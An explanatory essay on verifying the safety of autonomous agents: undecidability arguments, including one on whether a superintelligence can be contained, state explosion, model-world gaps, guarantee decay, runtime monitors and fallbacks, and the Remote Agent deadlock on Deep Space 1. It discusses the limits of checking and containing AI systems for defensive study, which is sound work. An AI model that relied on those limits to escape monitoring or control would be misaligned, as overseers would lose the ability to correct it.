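# Checking the safety of AI agents in changing environments when complete proof is out of reach

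## Why no proof covers every situation

Safety verification of AI agents means establishing, before release and during use, that a system that chooses its own actions stays within stated limits. Such agents include spacecraft that plan their own operations, warehouse robots, driverless taxis, and language models that operate software for a user. The strongest evidence a developer can offer is a mathematical proof. Formal verification, which produces such proofs, has worked well for chips and device drivers, largely because engineers can describe their surroundings almost completely. Nobody can describe a warehouse floor or a city street that completely. An agent there meets situations its designers never listed, and its surroundings keep changing after the check. Developers therefore prove or test selected properties, parts or conditions, and release the agent based on the results.

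Four obstacles prevent a complete proof that an agent is safe: the limits of computation, the number of possible situations, the difference between any model and the world, and change. Engineers can do much more about some of these than others.

### The three parts of a guarantee

The owner of a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse, where people and forklifts also move, would want to know that it will not run into anyone. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) uses a similar robot as an illustration. To prove that the robot will not hit anyone, an engineer needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to prove. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists these as the inputs of a typical formal verification.

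A property is a precise statement about behaviour that each run of the system either keeps or breaks. For example, "The robot is never in motion within half a metre of a person" is a property, but "The robot is careful" is too vague to be one. The environment model, which some authors call a world model, is the mathematical description of the surroundings that the proof uses. A verification program takes the system, the property and the environment model, and returns yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a concrete run that breaks the property.

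A guarantee can be strict or probabilistic. A strict guarantee is a proof that the property holds in every run the model's assumptions allow. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) describes this as the classical approach, with models that cover all possible behaviours of both system and environment. A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the probability of a violation within some period is at most δ, where δ might be one in a million. It requires a model that also assigns probabilities to what people and forklifts do.

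A short calculation can prove a limited but strict guarantee for the robot. Suppose it drives at 1.5 metres per second, reacts within 0.2 seconds, and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1.2 seconds and 1.05 metres to stop. In that time, a person walking towards it at no more than 2 metres per second covers at most 2.4 metres, so the distance between them shrinks by at most 3.45 metres. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 4 metres, and stays still until everyone is farther away than that, it will always stop before anyone is closer than 0.55 metres.

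That proof covers infinitely many runs, but it assumes that the floors are dry, that nobody is running, and that the sensors register every person at 4 metres. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) includes the environment as a separate part of the verification task to make such assumptions explicit. Both forms of guarantee cover only runs of the model, so they don't establish that the real warehouse will produce only such runs.

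### No program can check every program

No program can take the code of any agent and determine, always correctly and in finite time, whether the agent keeps a given property. The argument goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the output is "stops", and stops if the output is "loops forever", so the checker would be wrong about that program either way.

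*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) extends this to harm with a short construction. In the warehouse, we can build a controller for any program T and input I. It keeps the robot parked while running T on I and, if T finishes, sends the robot at full speed into a crowded aisle. This controller breaks the property exactly when T stops. A universal safety checker could therefore determine, for every T and I, whether T stops, which Turing proved impossible. The argument works for any kind of harm. More generally, Rice's theorem (1953) covers any property of what programs do (as opposed to how their code looks) that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide such a property for all programs.

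*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) points out that anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see the forbidden act, but no finite record of good behaviour can prove that a program will never perform it. In one example, a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026. The program passed every test, in runs of up to a million steps. A control program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001, so the tests did work within the range they covered.

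A proof about a particular robot is still possible. The braking argument above is one, and it works because the braking rule is simple and runs no unknown programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

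Pérez-Acle's simulations fit that view. Among 2.2 million random programs for a toy computer, 1.6% were unsafe. For the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Random programs do not represent deployed agents well, and Pérez-Acle does not claim that they do, but the results suggest that the hard cases are mostly built on purpose.

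Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They grant that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but hold that a superintelligent machine would have to be able to run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. CSER answers that designers could build even a very capable system so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. They disagree about whether the agent has to run code that nobody has checked. A parcel robot does not have to, but an agent that writes and runs programs is much closer to the case Alfonseca and colleagues describe, and its developers have to restrict it in some other way, for example by limiting its running time.

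*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building systems that can be checked instead of trying to check arbitrary ones. A designer starts with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combines them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property, and infinitely many such systems can be built.

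Melo and colleagues mainly require that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network meets this requirement because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. An input of L bits has only 2^L possible values, so the question becomes decidable, though checking every case usually takes too much computation. They therefore prefer a filter. A judge function inspects each output at runtime, and if it rejects one, the system emits a harmless substitute that the judge is known to accept. These guarantees can fail for an agent that calls the network repeatedly until it reaches some goal, because the agent may never halt and the judge checks only single outputs. Melo and colleagues propose a counter, or an equivalent built into the network, that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The parcel robot would park after, say, 50,000 decisions.

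The reply overcomes the objection from Rice's theorem, but it moves the difficulty into the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this function is the main practical problem. To evaluate "drive on", the judge has to predict where people will walk and how well the brakes will grip, which requires a model of the environment. The substitute must also be harmless in every situation.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises a different objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that one configuration can be checked if its design is finite and always halts, but that the result does not carry over once the system rewrites itself. He proves that no algorithm can determine from a system's current certified safety whether that safety will survive its next self-modification. He also proves that for every bounded checking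 scheme that never rejects correct evidence, there is some sequence of versions in which the scheme certifies each one while the safety property remains violated.

These are worst-case results about a checker that must handle every possible self-modification. They don't apply if an engineer freezes the robot's controller, and Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can remain certified. An engineer can also recheck each new version before installing it, as long as every version stays within a checkable class. His stronger conclusion, that safety and generality exclude one another, depends on defining a general system as one capable of open-ended self-modification, which designers don't have to build.

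### Too many situations to try

Even if a controller is frozen, well structured and certain to halt, its environment can have too many possible states to check one by one. A warehouse with 20 movable objects, each of which can independently be in any of 10 positions, has 10^20 possible scenes. A computer that checked a billion scenes per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all, and each additional object would multiply that time by ten. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion, and it occurs even before the model includes battery levels, open doors or forklift speeds.

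A machine with m bits of memory has a finite number of states, 2^m, so every question about a real computer is decidable in principle. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take on the order of 2^m steps on some program with about m bits of state, and that, up to constants, it needs more memory than the programs it checks. Melo and colleagues argue informally that certifying a computer would take a much larger computer, which would itself need certifying. They suggest that designers aim for systems with about 2^80 states instead of 2^1,000,000, the number for a single megabit of memory, but even 2^80 is far too many to check one at a time.

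Model checking automatically searches every state of a finite model for a run that breaks a property. Verification tools rarely examine states one at a time, because they can represent an enormous set of states with a single logical formula or diagram. This may make 10^20 states manageable if the system is regular enough, but in an irregular system the formulas grow until they save no work. A neural network inside the controller also adds a lot of computation.

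The other option is to discard detail. The braking proof did this implicitly by reducing each of the 10^20 scenes to one number, the distance to the nearest person. Such an abstraction is sound only if the discarded detail doesn't affect the property being proved, or if an assumption covers it. Here the discarded detail includes the shelving. A person can step out from behind a rack one metre ahead without ever having crossed the 4-metre mark in view of the sensors.

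Simple checks also reject safe systems. Pérez-Acle classified every machine with three, four or five states in a small formal family and compared the exact answer with a crude rule that admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. A widely used verifier for small programs that extend an operating system's kernel also admits only the programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. That is tolerable for kernel extensions because their authors can rewrite the code until it passes, but the people and forklifts around an agent can't be rewritten that way.

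### The model and the warehouse

Even if the computation succeeds and the verifier returns yes, that answer applies only to the environment model. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2020) calls the difference between design-time models and the real world the "reality gap", and ranks the operating environment as arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems.

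A little spilled oil on the warehouse floor can invalidate the proof's guarantee. If the oil halves the braking force, the robot takes 2.2 seconds to stop, including the reaction time, and travels 1.8 metres. The person can cover 4.4 metres in that time, so together they can close a distance of 6.2 metres. The robot may hit the person because it began to brake when they were only 4 metres apart. The proof's reasoning is still valid, but its premise about the braking force is no longer true.

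Engineers can broaden the model to allow for oil, runners and people stepping out of nowhere. They routinely do this when checking device drivers, using a model that may include more behaviour than the real surroundings ever show. Seshia and colleagues explain that this works badly for a car in rush-hour traffic, because it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model broad enough to be on the safe side produces so many spurious counterexamples that the results are useless. If the parcel robot's model allows a person to appear anywhere at any moment, no moving robot satisfies the property, and the only controller that passes is one that never leaves its charging station. Any restriction that allows a useful robot to pass is an assumption that may not hold in the warehouse.

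Learning the model from data moves the problem to situations where data are sparse. In Delgrange's warehouse example, a robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the prediction is wrong because the training data did not include the forklift traffic there.

Crude models can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found during a robot's field test. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to find faults with limited resources, but it is weaker evidence about faults that the field test never triggered, which are the ones a guarantee is supposed to exclude.

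A more modest approach is to state the assumptions and check them with a run-time monitor, which is software that watches a system in use and reports when a property or an assumption is broken. Seshia and colleagues propose that designers look for assumptions that are sufficient for the property and easy to monitor. Dinh and Holvoet apply a similar idea to drones in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*. They collect the assumptions the drone's decisions need, rather than modelling the whole environment, and then prove that these assumptions imply the property. The assumptions come partly from knowledge of the application and partly from the counterexamples that the model checker returns.

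Monitoring can detect a problem too late. In the braking example, the robot can measure its deceleration and detect that the floor is slippery, but only after it has begun to brake. By then somebody may already be within 4 metres.

### Two worlds with the same past

The warehouse example has so far assumed that conditions stay the same. In a non-stationary environment, the rules or probabilities change over time, so earlier measurements may not hold later. This change creates an obstacle that more computing power or data cannot remove.

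Suppose an aisle crossing has signal lights. When the robot's light is green, the forklifts have red, and the robot crosses at full speed. In world A, this arrangement lasts forever. World B is identical until time T, when a contractor rewires the lights so that robots and forklifts get green together. Every sensor reading, delivery and near miss up to T is the same in both worlds, but after T, crossing on green is safe in A and fatal in B.

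Any check that finishes before T works from the same log in both worlds, so it approves the crossing with the same probability p in both. It therefore wrongly approves in world B with probability p and wrongly refuses in world A with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1 whatever the method and however long the log. A theorem in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) generalizes this. If a fair coin selects one of two probabilistic models and an observer sees a run of fixed length, the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + ½d, where d is the distance between the distributions of such runs. Before T that distance is zero, so the best guess is right with probability ½.

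Observations after T distinguish the worlds, but they help only if the first difference appears before the harm. In world B, the first sign of the new wiring may be a forklift in the crossing, which could be too late to prevent the harm.

A guarantee is still possible if an assumption rules out one of the two worlds, or if the robot behaves in a way that is safe in both. The usual assumption is bounded change, which means that the world can change only so far or so fast. The proof then doesn't have to cover World B, with its overnight rewiring. Whether World B can actually happen depends on contractors and maintenance schedules.

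Behaviour that is safe in both worlds usually means a fallback, a simple behaviour such as stopping that a system switches to when its normal behaviour can no longer be trusted. If the robot stops at every crossing and waits for a person to wave it through, the wiring does not matter, but the robot delivers fewer parcels. Stopping is also safe only in some circumstances, since a robot that stops in front of a fire exit or in the path of a reversing forklift creates a new hazard. A fallback therefore still depends on an assumption, but often a smaller one that is easier to check.

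Delgrange describes a related learning method, safe policy improvement. It keeps a set of plausible world models consistent with the data and accepts a change in the robot's behaviour only if it is an improvement under all of them. World B is consistent with every observation made before T. A method that counted every such world as plausible would never approve crossing on green, so any usable version has to exclude worlds that change abruptly after the data end. Its definition of "plausible" therefore again assumes bounded change. Delgrange adds that existing versions need a great deal of data and do not scale to general settings.

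### How fast a guarantee decays

If the environment changes by a bounded amount, we can calculate how much a guarantee weakens. Suppose an engineer has proved that, in the environment model, the probability of a violation within H steps is at most δ, but the real warehouse differs slightly from the model. We measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. We assume that the controller stays fixed and that, from every scene, the true distribution of the next scene is within ε of the modelled one.

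The derivation rests on overlap, the approach that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use for a closely related result. For each possible next scene, take the smaller of the two probabilities, then add these up. The sum is the probability that model and world have in common, and if the distance is at most ε, the sum is at least 1 − ε. (Lobel and Parr measure distance on a scale twice as large, so their ε/2 is the ε here.)

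Start model and world from the same scene, and treat a violation as permanent, so that a run which has broken the property stays marked as broken. After one step the two share at least 1 − ε of their probability. In the next step at least a fraction 1 − ε of that shared part remains shared, which leaves (1 − ε)². After H steps at least (1 − ε)^H remains. A violation in the real warehouse then lies either in the shared part, where the model counts it too and where it has probability at most δ, or in the unshared part, which has probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H. Hence

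probability of a real violation within H steps ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

For example, a robot might make one decision per second, with δ = 10^-6 and ε = 10^-4, values small enough that the proof is strong and the model looks excellent.

| Steps H | Working time | Bound on the probability of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | under 2 minutes | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | about 2 hours 47 minutes | 0.63 |
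| 28,800 | one 8-hour shift | 0.94 |

The proved figure δ contributes almost nothing to any row, so lowering it from one in a million to one in a billion would leave the table unchanged. To keep the bound near 0.01 for 10,000 steps, the model has to be a hundred times more accurate, with ε around 10^-6. Evidence for such accuracy is hard to collect, because ruling out even one unmodelled event of that probability with 95% confidence takes about three million observations under the same circumstances in which the event never occurs.

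Bian and Abate prove that the error for any property over k steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, and they show that some pairs of models reach this bound exactly. In their example, one model never enters the bad state and the other enters it with probability ε at each step. The same would hold for a warehouse where a forklift runs the red light once in 10,000 crossings but always stops in the model, if each step is a crossing and each lapse ends in a collision. Many mismatches do less harm, and an error about the colour of the parcels does not change the violation probability at all. But the general formula cannot be tightened without more information about where the errors lie. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as showing that such bounds are tight, and concludes that progress has to come from better ways of learning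 the model.

The same formula is useful over short periods. Bian and Abate apply it to a toy weather model with ε = 0.001 and calculate the chance of two consecutive rainy days among the next three. Their simplified model gives 0.3654, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003, and the exact answer is 0.3658.

Bian and Abate show that a looser definition of closeness, common in earlier work, gives no useful bound. It groups similar states together and compares only the probabilities of whole groups. For example, floor conditions might range from dry to soaked in small steps, with each condition nearly the same as the next. A model that groups them all as "floor" may match the warehouse perfectly on how often the robot is on the floor, even though the robot always stops in time from the dry end and never does from the soaked end. In Bian and Abate's construction, two states that count as nearly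 equivalent differ completely after two steps.

The calculation also assumes that ε is constant. If the warehouse drifts steadily away from the model, so that the one-step difference grows by η with each step, the same argument gives a bound of δ + 1 − (1 − η)(1 − 2η)…(1 − Hη). With η = 10^-8, this is about 0.005 after 1,000 steps and 0.39 after 10,000. While the numbers are small, the risk grows with the square of the time since the last check, and an engineer can bring it back down by updating the model at regular intervals. An abrupt change like the rewired crossing makes the formula useless, because the one-step difference jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and the bound rises to 1, which is true of any probability.

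### Four ways a check can be partial

A full guarantee establishes that a system has a given property in every run under a given environment model. Real checks fall short in one or more ways. They may cover fewer properties than people care about, only part of the system, narrower conditions than the agent will meet, or only sampled or short runs. Dinh and Holvoet's verification of a drone that inspects pylons by visiting set points in order illustrates all four limits.

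| The check covers | Warehouse robot | Pylon-inspection drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer properties | Keeping away from people, but not keeping fire exits clear | Three examples: land only at the set location, fly only after a start command, eventually visit every inspection point. None concerns collisions |
| Part of the system | The braking rule, but not the camera software that detects people | The decision rules and the code that sorts sensor readings into categories, but not perception or motion control |
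| Narrower conditions | Dry floors and walking pace | Surroundings that satisfy the stated assumptions, for example that altitude rises when the drone executes its take-off action |
| Sampled or short runs | 10,000 simulated crossings, or every run of up to 50 steps | With unbounded quantities such as distance, a search for counterexamples up to a fixed length, which can miss longer ones |

The entries interact, because covering more runs can require a less accurate environment model. Dinh and Holvoet can make the drone's search complete by rounding distances and battery levels to a limited range of whole numbers, but the rounded model represents the flight less faithfully.

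Three of the four shortfalls have a standard engineering answer. Where a proof covers only part of the system, Luckcuck recommends an architecture in which the verified part keeps failures of the unverified part from spreading, so that the braking rule overrides the route planner. This does not help if the camera misses the person, because the braking rule depends on the camera. Where the proof covers only certain conditions, developers can publish them as the system's operating conditions, the range of situations for which they have checked and approved it, and install a monitor that triggers a fallback when the robot leaves that range. Where the check covers only short runs, they can limit how long the robot works before they check it again. A missing property has no comparable answer. If nobody wrote down that the robot must keep fire exits clear, the proof does not cover that requirement,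 no monitor checks for it, and the robot can block an exit without violating any listed property.

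## Checking the decision software of a spacecraft and an uncrewed aircraft

In May 1999 NASA gave an AI program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched seven months earlier to test new technologies. Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine, and worked out the commands on board. Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of its code and found serious errors. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the program froze within a day in flight because of the same kind of error, in code the group had not checked.

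### From 3,000 lines of code to a searchable model

Remote Agent had a planner, a fault-diagnosis module, and an Executive that carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. These tasks could conflict, for example if one needed the camera on and another tried to turn it off, so the Executive kept a lock table. Before a task could bring about a condition such as "camera on", it had to lock that condition, which stopped other tasks from changing it. A separate database recorded which conditions held on board. If a locked condition failed, the table no longer matched the database. A background task, the daemon, waited until either changed, compared the two, and interrupted any task that relied on a failed condition.

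In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues checked these operations with SPIN, a model checker. SPIN accepts only programs in its own modelling language, and the full Executive, written in LISP, had far too many states to search. So the group turned roughly 3,000 lines of LISP into a 500-line model by hand, which took about 12 person-weeks. The model kept the operations on the lock table, included only a few tasks and conditions, and dropped most other details.

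They then stated two properties. The release property requires every task to release all its locks before it ends. The group wrote it as a test at the end of each task, so that SPIN would report any run that got there with a lock still held. The abort property concerns whole runs, and they wrote it in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic:

always (a locked condition fails → eventually every task that relies on it stops)

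A counterexample to the abort property is a run in which a condition fails and some task that needs it carries on forever.

SPIN searches states, each made up of the point every task has reached in its code and the value of every variable. It starts from the initial state and tries each task that could move next. When it reaches a state it has already visited, it goes back and tries another branch, until no new states remain. This takes much less work than trying every order of events. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, but they can be at only 121 pairs of positions. SPIN also skips orders that differ from one it has already covered only in the sequence of steps that don't affect each other. The versions of the Remote Agent model had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and each search took 20 seconds or less.

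The searches revealed five errors. One broke the release property, three broke the abort property, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The release error occurred when the daemon interrupted a task just before it released a lock, so the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the code except the release step against such interruptions. They told the Ames group that they would probably not have found these errors without the searches.

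The check was better at finding errors than at ruling them out. Every error in the model was also an error in the LISP code, but nobody had proved that every error in the code was also in the model. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed other errors when they simplified the program.

### A signal sent too early

One of the three abort errors was in the daemon. Each change to the lock table or the database raised a counter by one and sent a signal. After comparing the table with the database, the daemon checked the counters and, if they had not changed since its last pass, started waiting for the next signal. If a condition failed in the short gap between the check and the wait, the signal went out before the daemon was waiting for it and had no effect. The daemon then waited while a task relied on a condition that no longer held. Havelund and colleagues suggested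 putting the check and the start of the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code during which the computer may not switch to another task.

The code that failed in flight had the same gap, but two of its tasks depended on each other's signals. Task 1 needed signal A from task 2, which needed signal B from task 1.

| Moment | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Looks at its counter, finds no new signal A, and is about to wait | Still working |
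| 2 | Paused by the scheduler before it starts waiting | Sends signal A. The counter rises, but no task is waiting, so the signal wakes nothing |
| 3 | Still paused | Finds no new signal B and starts waiting for one |
| 4 | Resumes and starts waiting for signal A | Waiting for signal B |

Each task now waits for a signal that only the other can send, so they are deadlocked and neither will ever run again. If task 2 had sent signal A slightly earlier, task 1 would have detected the higher counter. If task 2 had sent it slightly later, task 1 would already have been waiting, and the signal would have woken it.

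### The flight

The flight team tested Remote Agent thoroughly. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes how the team ran most tests on cheap simulators, the fastest of which ran at seven times real time, and fixed over 800 bugs in six months. Realistic test equipment was scarce, and on one realistic testbed the team could run only 10 tests in four weeks. The deadlock did not appear in over 300 hours of system-level testing, although the two tasks had thousands of chances to deadlock.

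Even 3,000 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only errors that occur in more than about one in a thousand runs, and only if flight conditions match the tests. Testers don't control the timing of tasks, which depends on what else the computer is doing. Conditions in flight did differ a little. The planner searched for its first plan differently than it had on the ground. This worried the team until they traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that didn't match the ground copy. Nayak and colleagues do not connect this mismatch with the deadlock.

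Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May, and a telemetry packet confirmed this at 11:04 Pacific time. At around 7:00 the next morning, the team realized that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The Executive was stuck, but the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were working normally. The engineers collected what information they could and stopped the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives complete.

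They could do this safely because the designers had provided a fallback. Ground control or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. All its communication with the spacecraft passed through a manager program, part of the ordinary flight software, that could cut the connection. The team had also tested what would happen if Remote Agent used too much memory, processor time or bandwidth. These precautions required only that the spacecraft be able to operate without Remote Agent, so nobody had to foresee the deadlock.

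By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the missing critical section, and they soon had a patch. The mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought it had received too little testing and considered the deadlock very unlikely to recur in the six-hour run that would cover the remaining objectives. The project had been similarly cautious about late changes before the flight, when its review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10. Every fix altered software that had already passed its tests, and there was no time to repeat them all, so leaving a known, rare error in place seemed safer than risking an unknown one.

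The team prepared a procedure in case the deadlock came back, and ran the shorter scenario on Friday. During the run, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence. Its record of the spacecraft's state was then wrong, but this turned out to be harmless, and the run met all the remaining objectives.

### Finding the error again over a weekend

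The Ames group wanted to know whether their tools could have found the deadlock before the flight. They received the Executive's code that Friday without being told where the error was, and gave themselves the weekend to find it. One team read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they gave these to a second team and explained the code's structure, but not what they suspected. By Sunday morning the second team had written a small model in Java, and a tool called Java PathFinder had translated it for SPIN, which reported the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

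This model also had to leave out some detail. The counters in the real program can grow without limit, which would give the search infinitely many states, so the team made them return to 0 after 2. They had no proof that this preserved every error. The team later solved this problem with a tool it was developing, which replaced the counters with yes-or-no statements, such as "the two counts are equal", and checked the replacement automatically.

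The exercise is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, since writing the Java model took about two hours. It is weaker evidence that the group would have found the error in the whole Executive without help, because they knew that the failure involved signals between a planner process and an Executive process, and members of both teams recognized the pattern from 1997.

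The group had not checked this code in 1997 because the work was meant to evaluate the method, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and they did not have the resources to model everything. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. The 1997 results were still correct for the code they covered, but by 1999 the spacecraft was running other code as well.

### Proving the choice instead of the outcome

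The properties checked in Remote Agent concerned the program's own bookkeeping. An uncrewed aircraft in shared airspace also has to deal with other aircraft, whose behaviour nobody can model precisely. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) propose leaving the physical world out of the proof. They prove that the software never chooses an action that is wrong given the information it has, and leave it to other methods to check whether that information is correct.

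This approach works for systems built in layers. At the top, a small program called the agent makes the main decisions, such as where to fly or whether to avoid something. An autopilot carries them out, and below it are the engines and sensors. Engineers can analyse the autopilot mathematically and in simulation, and test the hardware, so only the agent needs a formal proof.

The agent stores beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is a stored statement, such as "an object is approaching", which other software adds or removes as sensor readings change. A plan specifies what the agent does when a certain belief or goal appears. Because the sensor software reduces its measurements to beliefs, the agent has far fewer situations to distinguish than the autopilot.

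In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) establish that the agent never believes that something bad is happening, whereas a conventional proof tries to establish that nothing bad ever happens. They first list every perception the agent's program can receive. Each time the program reads its sensors, the model checker tries every combination of these perceptions, so an agent with four yes-or-no perceptions has 16 possible inputs at each reading. The checker runs the actual agent program, which avoids the hand translation that took so long for Remote Agent.

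A proof of this kind assumes nothing about the order of the agent's perceptions, so a new traffic pattern cannot invalidate it as long as the agent still receives the same types of information. In the warehouse example, the proof would still be correct after the signal lights were rewired. But it would show only that the robot crosses when it believes the light is green, which is no longer safe.

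Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the approach by comparing the agent to a pilot. Safety arguments for crewed aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to fly safely, but engineers can prove the equivalent claim for an agent. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) recommend the same approach in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that designers only partially know the environments of robots and similar systems, and suggest that it may be practical to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has.

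### An aircraft that turns right

The first aircraft study, *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, used SPIN, the same tool as the Remote Agent check. Webster, Fisher and colleagues modelled a basic control system and checked it against some of the UK's Rules of the Air, then built a more advanced version. The rules are about 15,000 words long and some are ambiguous, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) concludes that formalizing all of them would not be feasible. A fuller study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, covers 23 properties and adds flight simulation.

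One rule requires two aircraft that approach head-on, with a danger of collision, to turn right. The corresponding property is:

always (the agent believes an object is approaching head-on → the agent believes the aircraft's direction is to the right)

The model checker confirmed that the agent keeps this property whatever perceptions arrive. The following cases show how much that covers.

| What happens | Beliefs | Property | Likely result |
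| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sensors detect an oncoming aircraft and the turn works | Object approaching, direction right | Kept | The aircraft pass safely |
| The sensors detect it, but the agent flies straight on | Object approaching | Broken | Possible collision |
| The sensors miss it | Neither | Kept | Possible collision |
| The sensors detect it and the turn fails, but the instruments report a right turn | Object approaching, direction right | Kept | Possible collision |
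| The sensors report an aircraft that is not there | Object approaching, direction right | Kept | An unnecessary turn |

The proof rules out only the second case. When the sensors miss the other aircraft, the "if" part of the property is false, so the agent satisfies the property whatever it does. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit, and call an agent "innocent" if it caused harm only because its beliefs were inaccurate. Investigators can use this distinction to decide whether to repair the decision software or the sensors, but it does not make a collision from a missed detection less likely. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes this type of analysis as necessary but not sufficient for confidence in autonomous aircraft.

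Russell and colleagues point out that a verified system can also fail because the requirement is wrong. The aircraft rules show how easily this can happen. The formula for head-on approaches omits the rule's words about a danger of collision. Another rule requires aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. An agent that met an oncoming aircraft there would have to turn right under one rule and left under the other. The formal version of the aerodrome rule avoids this conflict only if it applies to ordinary navigation turns but not evasive ones. Writing the rules as formulas at least exposes such problems, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster count this among its benefits.

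The method can also find mistakes in the agent. In another example, a satellite has to stay on a set path. No one can prove that it will, because a broken fuel line could push it off. But the team could prove that if the agent detects that it has left the path, it will form the intention to return. To prove that it eventually gets back, they had to assume that its manoeuvres work. Some attempted proofs failed and revealed bugs. For example, if the satellite received a message to go somewhere else while it was recovering, it could try to reach two places at once.

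However, the agent has to be small. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fisher says that verifying very large agents is likely to be infeasible. He hopes an agent will need only 100 or 1,000 rules where a network might need 100,000 nodes. Language-model agents do not fit this design. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), checks before release require a finite workflow fixed in advance, but these agents plan as they go.

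### Detecting when an assumption fails

Trying every combination of perceptions takes time, and many combinations are implausible. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) studied a cruise-control agent with four perceptions: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. They wanted to prove that, once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually either believe this again or brake. With every combination allowed, the checker searched 949 states in about 19 minutes. When they assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once, it searched 355 states in less than 5 minutes, but the proof then held only if drivers behaved as assumed.

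The original agent could override the driver, which many people consider unacceptable in a car, so the team made a second version without that ability. Without assumptions, the property was now false, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions would prevent the car from ever braking. The proof succeeded when the team assumed that drivers never do this. But the team then caused a crash in a simulated motorway by accelerating when it was unsafe.

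They write the assumptions once, in a formal language, and generate both the environment model for the proof and a run-time monitor from them, so the monitor checks exactly what the proof assumed. In the simulation, the monitor reported the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. If a violation occurs during testing, developers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. If it occurs in use, Ferrando and colleagues recommend handing control to a person or a failsafe system, or reassessing safety on the spot.

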